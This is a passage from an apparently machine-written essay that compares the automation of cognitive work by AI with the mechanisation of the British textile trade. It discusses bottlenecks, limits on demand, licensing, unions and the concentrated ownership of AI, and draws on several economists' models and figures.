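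There is more evidence for the second step, in which the scarce stage becomes a target for automation. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a model from 2023 was almost useless at designing experiments, and the best model of 2026 beat the human experts. It is only an inference that this happened because experimental design had become a bottleneck, since AI companies wanted to automate research anyway. But the weavers' boom lasted about twenty years partly because mechanics needed that long to build a good loom. If AI can master a neighbouring skill in three years, people with that skill may never have much of a boom.

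Job advertisements would probably show the pattern before salaries did. Advertised pay for reviewing, testing and design would rise relative to pay for other software work, then drop once AI could do those tasks well. If that rise never happened, the comparison with the weavers would fail on this point.

### Who would buy the extra thinking

Britain's mills could expand for decades because foreigners bought so much of their cloth. One country might do the same with AI services, but not every country can at once, because one country's exports are another's imports. For AI services to expand that way worldwide, people would have to want much more cognitive work than they buy now.

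Demand for some cognitive work would soon reach a limit. A family that owns enough shirts can still buy curtains, but a manager has only so many hours to read reports. Cognitive work that nobody has to read, such as code that runs in the background or the search for new drugs, is limited instead by the next stage of the process. Ten times as many promising drugs would create jobs for people who run clinical trials, much as cheap yarn created jobs for weavers, but only if hospitals and regulators could handle ten times as many trials.

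Mokyr suggests tailored services. He told Aventine that almost everyone gets the same treatment in education and medicine because adjusting it to each person is too expensive, and that AI could change that. Whether this would create jobs depends on whether people or AI provide the service. Suppose a school has one teacher for every 30 pupils, and AI prepares lessons and marks work so well that one tutor can guide ten pupils individually. The school would then need three tutors for every teacher it had before, and somebody, usually the taxpayer, would have to pay three salaries instead of one. If AI could guide the pupils by itself, the school might need no tutors.

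Mokyr also thinks ageing populations will run short of workers, not jobs. People now work far fewer hours over a lifetime than they did a century ago, and women's entry into paid work can no longer make up the difference. He may be right about the total, but some people can still be out of work during a national labour shortage. Early mills were short of workers while former hand spinners in other parts of the country had no work. A shortage of nurses would not much help a 23-year-old trained as a programmer, at least until they retrained.

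The best evidence on demand so far comes from software, where output in France and the United States has grown while employment has fallen. For employment not to fall, the amount people buy must grow at least as fast as output per worker. This is easier to check in industries with a countable product, such as cloth or cars, than in software or legal advice, where there is no agreed unit of output. For most cognitive work, the number of people employed may therefore be the only practical guide to whether demand is keeping pace.

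### Votes, licences and owners

British textile workers had almost no legal power. Few could vote or lawfully join together to raise wages, and Parliament repealed the old apprenticeship rules in 1814. Workers in rich democracies now have the vote and lawful unions, and governments can help them in ways that did not exist in 1800. Some work in medicine and law still requires a licence.

Licensing could matter a great deal if AI becomes able to do nearly everything. Korinek and Suh consider what would happen if society kept some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains but reduce output by a growing share. In the earlier table, keeping 40% of tasks for people would hold the wage at 4.7 instead of letting it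 fall to 1, but output per worker would be 11.8 instead of 21.

The public would pay for this protection. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who want to preserve professions for their own sake, such as by banning legal advice from AI. Lord Mansfield made a similar objection to the Manchester weavers' apprenticeship rules in 1759. The weavers lost the argument partly because plain weaving was easy to learn and bad cloth did little harm. Doctors have a stronger case, as long as patients are safer with them than with AI alone.

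Ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of textile machines was at the start of mechanisation. Cottage spinners could buy a small jenny, and larger employers took over the machines only later, but nobody can train a leading AI model at home. In Restrepo's model almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, so he suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), slides from a training institute in Vienna, more simply proposes using part of the extra output to compensate workers.

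Unions may also lose their main source of power, the strike, even though the law protects them. A few dozen mule spinners could stop a whole mill, which is largely why Lancashire owners kept paying them well. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". People can vote whether or not employers need them, so workers might have to rely on elections instead of strikes.

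On this point the textile record supports only the limited prediction that skilled groups who can legally control entry to their work will hold their position longer than those who cannot. Mule spinners kept their position after handloom weavers had lost theirs. Programmers and translators, who mostly need no licence, have less protection than doctors or lawyers. The nearest modern equivalent to the repeal of 1814 would be a law that let an AI system prescribe drugs or represent clients in court without a qualified person taking responsibility.
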